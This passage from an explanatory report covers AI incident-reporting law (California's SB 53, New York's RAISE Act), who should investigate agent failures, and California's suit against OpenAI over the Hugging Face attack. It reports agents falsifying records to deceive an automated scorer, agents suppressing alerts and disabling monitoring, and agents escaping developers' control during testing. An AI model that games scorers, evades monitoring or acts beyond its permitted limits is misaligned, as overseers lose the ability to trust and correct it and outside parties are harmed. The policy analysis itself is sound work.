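Unlike the frameworks, two US state laws create duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

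SB 53, as California enacted it in 2025, counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

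A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The false account number would almost certainly fall outside this definition, even if it diverted thousands of payments. The travel companies, the marketplace and the traveller would have no duty to report under SB 53, because none of them developed a frontier model. The model's developer might have a duty after a far more serious failure, but it might never learn that its model was involved. Other laws can require a company to tell people when their personal data leaks, but an agent can pay the wrong account without leaking any.

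The July attack on Hugging Face is a harder case. Nobody was killed or injured, so the fourth category is the most relevant. Some agents falsified records to deceive an automated scorer, but lawyers could dispute whether that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A deadline that starts at discovery would also have come late, because OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests only after Hugging Face had shut it down, as KQED reports. OpenAI disclosed the link the next day, well within either deadline.

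Under SB 53, incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law doesn't require the developer to warn the owner of the other agent or server involved, who may be the only person able to stop the damage. A victim can also file a report, as any member of the public can, but doesn't have to.

From 2027, the office is due to publish anonymised yearly summaries of critical incidents. These could ease the shortage of public information about failures that Reid and colleagues describe. Public databases mostly record failures that have already made the news, and companies keep quiet about the subtler ones they find internally, partly to protect their reputations. But the summaries will still omit most ordinary failures between agents, because few come near the legal threshold.

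### Who should investigate?

In a report, a developer tells the authorities what it believes happened. The case for outside investigators is that the developer usually holds most of the evidence and has a stake in how people interpret it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review from July, had to base its incident analysis on two companies' own accounts, written while they were still investigating, and names this as its most immediate limitation. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack went further, but OpenAI set its terms, including the period it covered.

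The case for outside investigation is stronger when the agents involved have several owners. If a false record passes through four companies, each has only a partial log and a reason to blame the others. An investigator with access to all four companies could combine their logs, but one invited by a single company could not. METR's proposal that outsiders investigate the most serious cases would therefore need more than voluntary cooperation if agents from several companies were involved.

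State attorneys general can compel answers, and several have begun to ask for them. The Iowa Attorney General announced that a coalition of them had demanded transparency from OpenAI, and in August Alabama issued a subpoena. However, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) described the investigation's subject as the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", which an investigation would normally have to establish. Prosecutors look for violations of the law and may have little interest in a technical cause that involved no violation.

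Developers have reasons to be wary of both kinds of investigator. Full transcripts can contain trade secrets and details that would help attackers, and a company might want to remove material before publication partly for this reason. What a company admits to investigators can also be used against it. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Critics can take the gap as proof that voluntary disclosure fails, while a company's lawyers may conclude that it should write less down. The two totals might also reflect different definitions of losing control, which an independent investigator could check.

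Aviation offers a partial answer, because US law keeps the accident board's reports out of civil suits for damages. This somewhat separates the search for causes from the dispute over who pays, though lawyers can still obtain much of the underlying evidence by other means. A similar rule for AI incidents would address the fear of lawsuits, but not the fear of losing secrets. Addressing that second fear would require confidential access and a limit on what a company may redact.

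### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The suit relies on two older kinds of law. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights a community shares.

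Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, ignored warning signs and misled the public about safety. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta also points to OpenAI's own publications (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

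OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He described its response since July as extensive and transparent, citing its technical report, the independent report, stronger safeguards and a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He wrote that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry. OpenAI has also said that the incident did not affect its customers' data or its services. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

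The state is seeking court orders that would force OpenAI to change its practices, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. It is also seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. It would be $400,000 if both defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, but $5 billion if they committed one for each of a million misled users.

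The nuisance claim may be harder to predict than the claim about misleading statements. The known victim was one company, so the court will have to decide whether a risk to the wider public is enough. The court will probably also consider whether the harm was foreseeable, and the message boards that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June help the state on that point. If the state wins, developers will have a strong financial reason to isolate and monitor their tests. They may also publish less about what goes wrong, because the complaint draws heavily on OpenAI's disclosures.

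A ruling would leave open the most difficult question about liability, which is who is responsible when several organisations contribute to a harm. OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and set up the test, so there is little doubt about whose agents they were. But when the traveller's agent loses her money, the hotel directory may have held the false entry, the travel company's agent may have passed it on, and a fourth company may have trained the model that treated it as true. Reid and colleagues point out that some harms come from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive contributor for a victim to sue. They leave it to lawyers and regulators to decide whether existing law can handle such cases.
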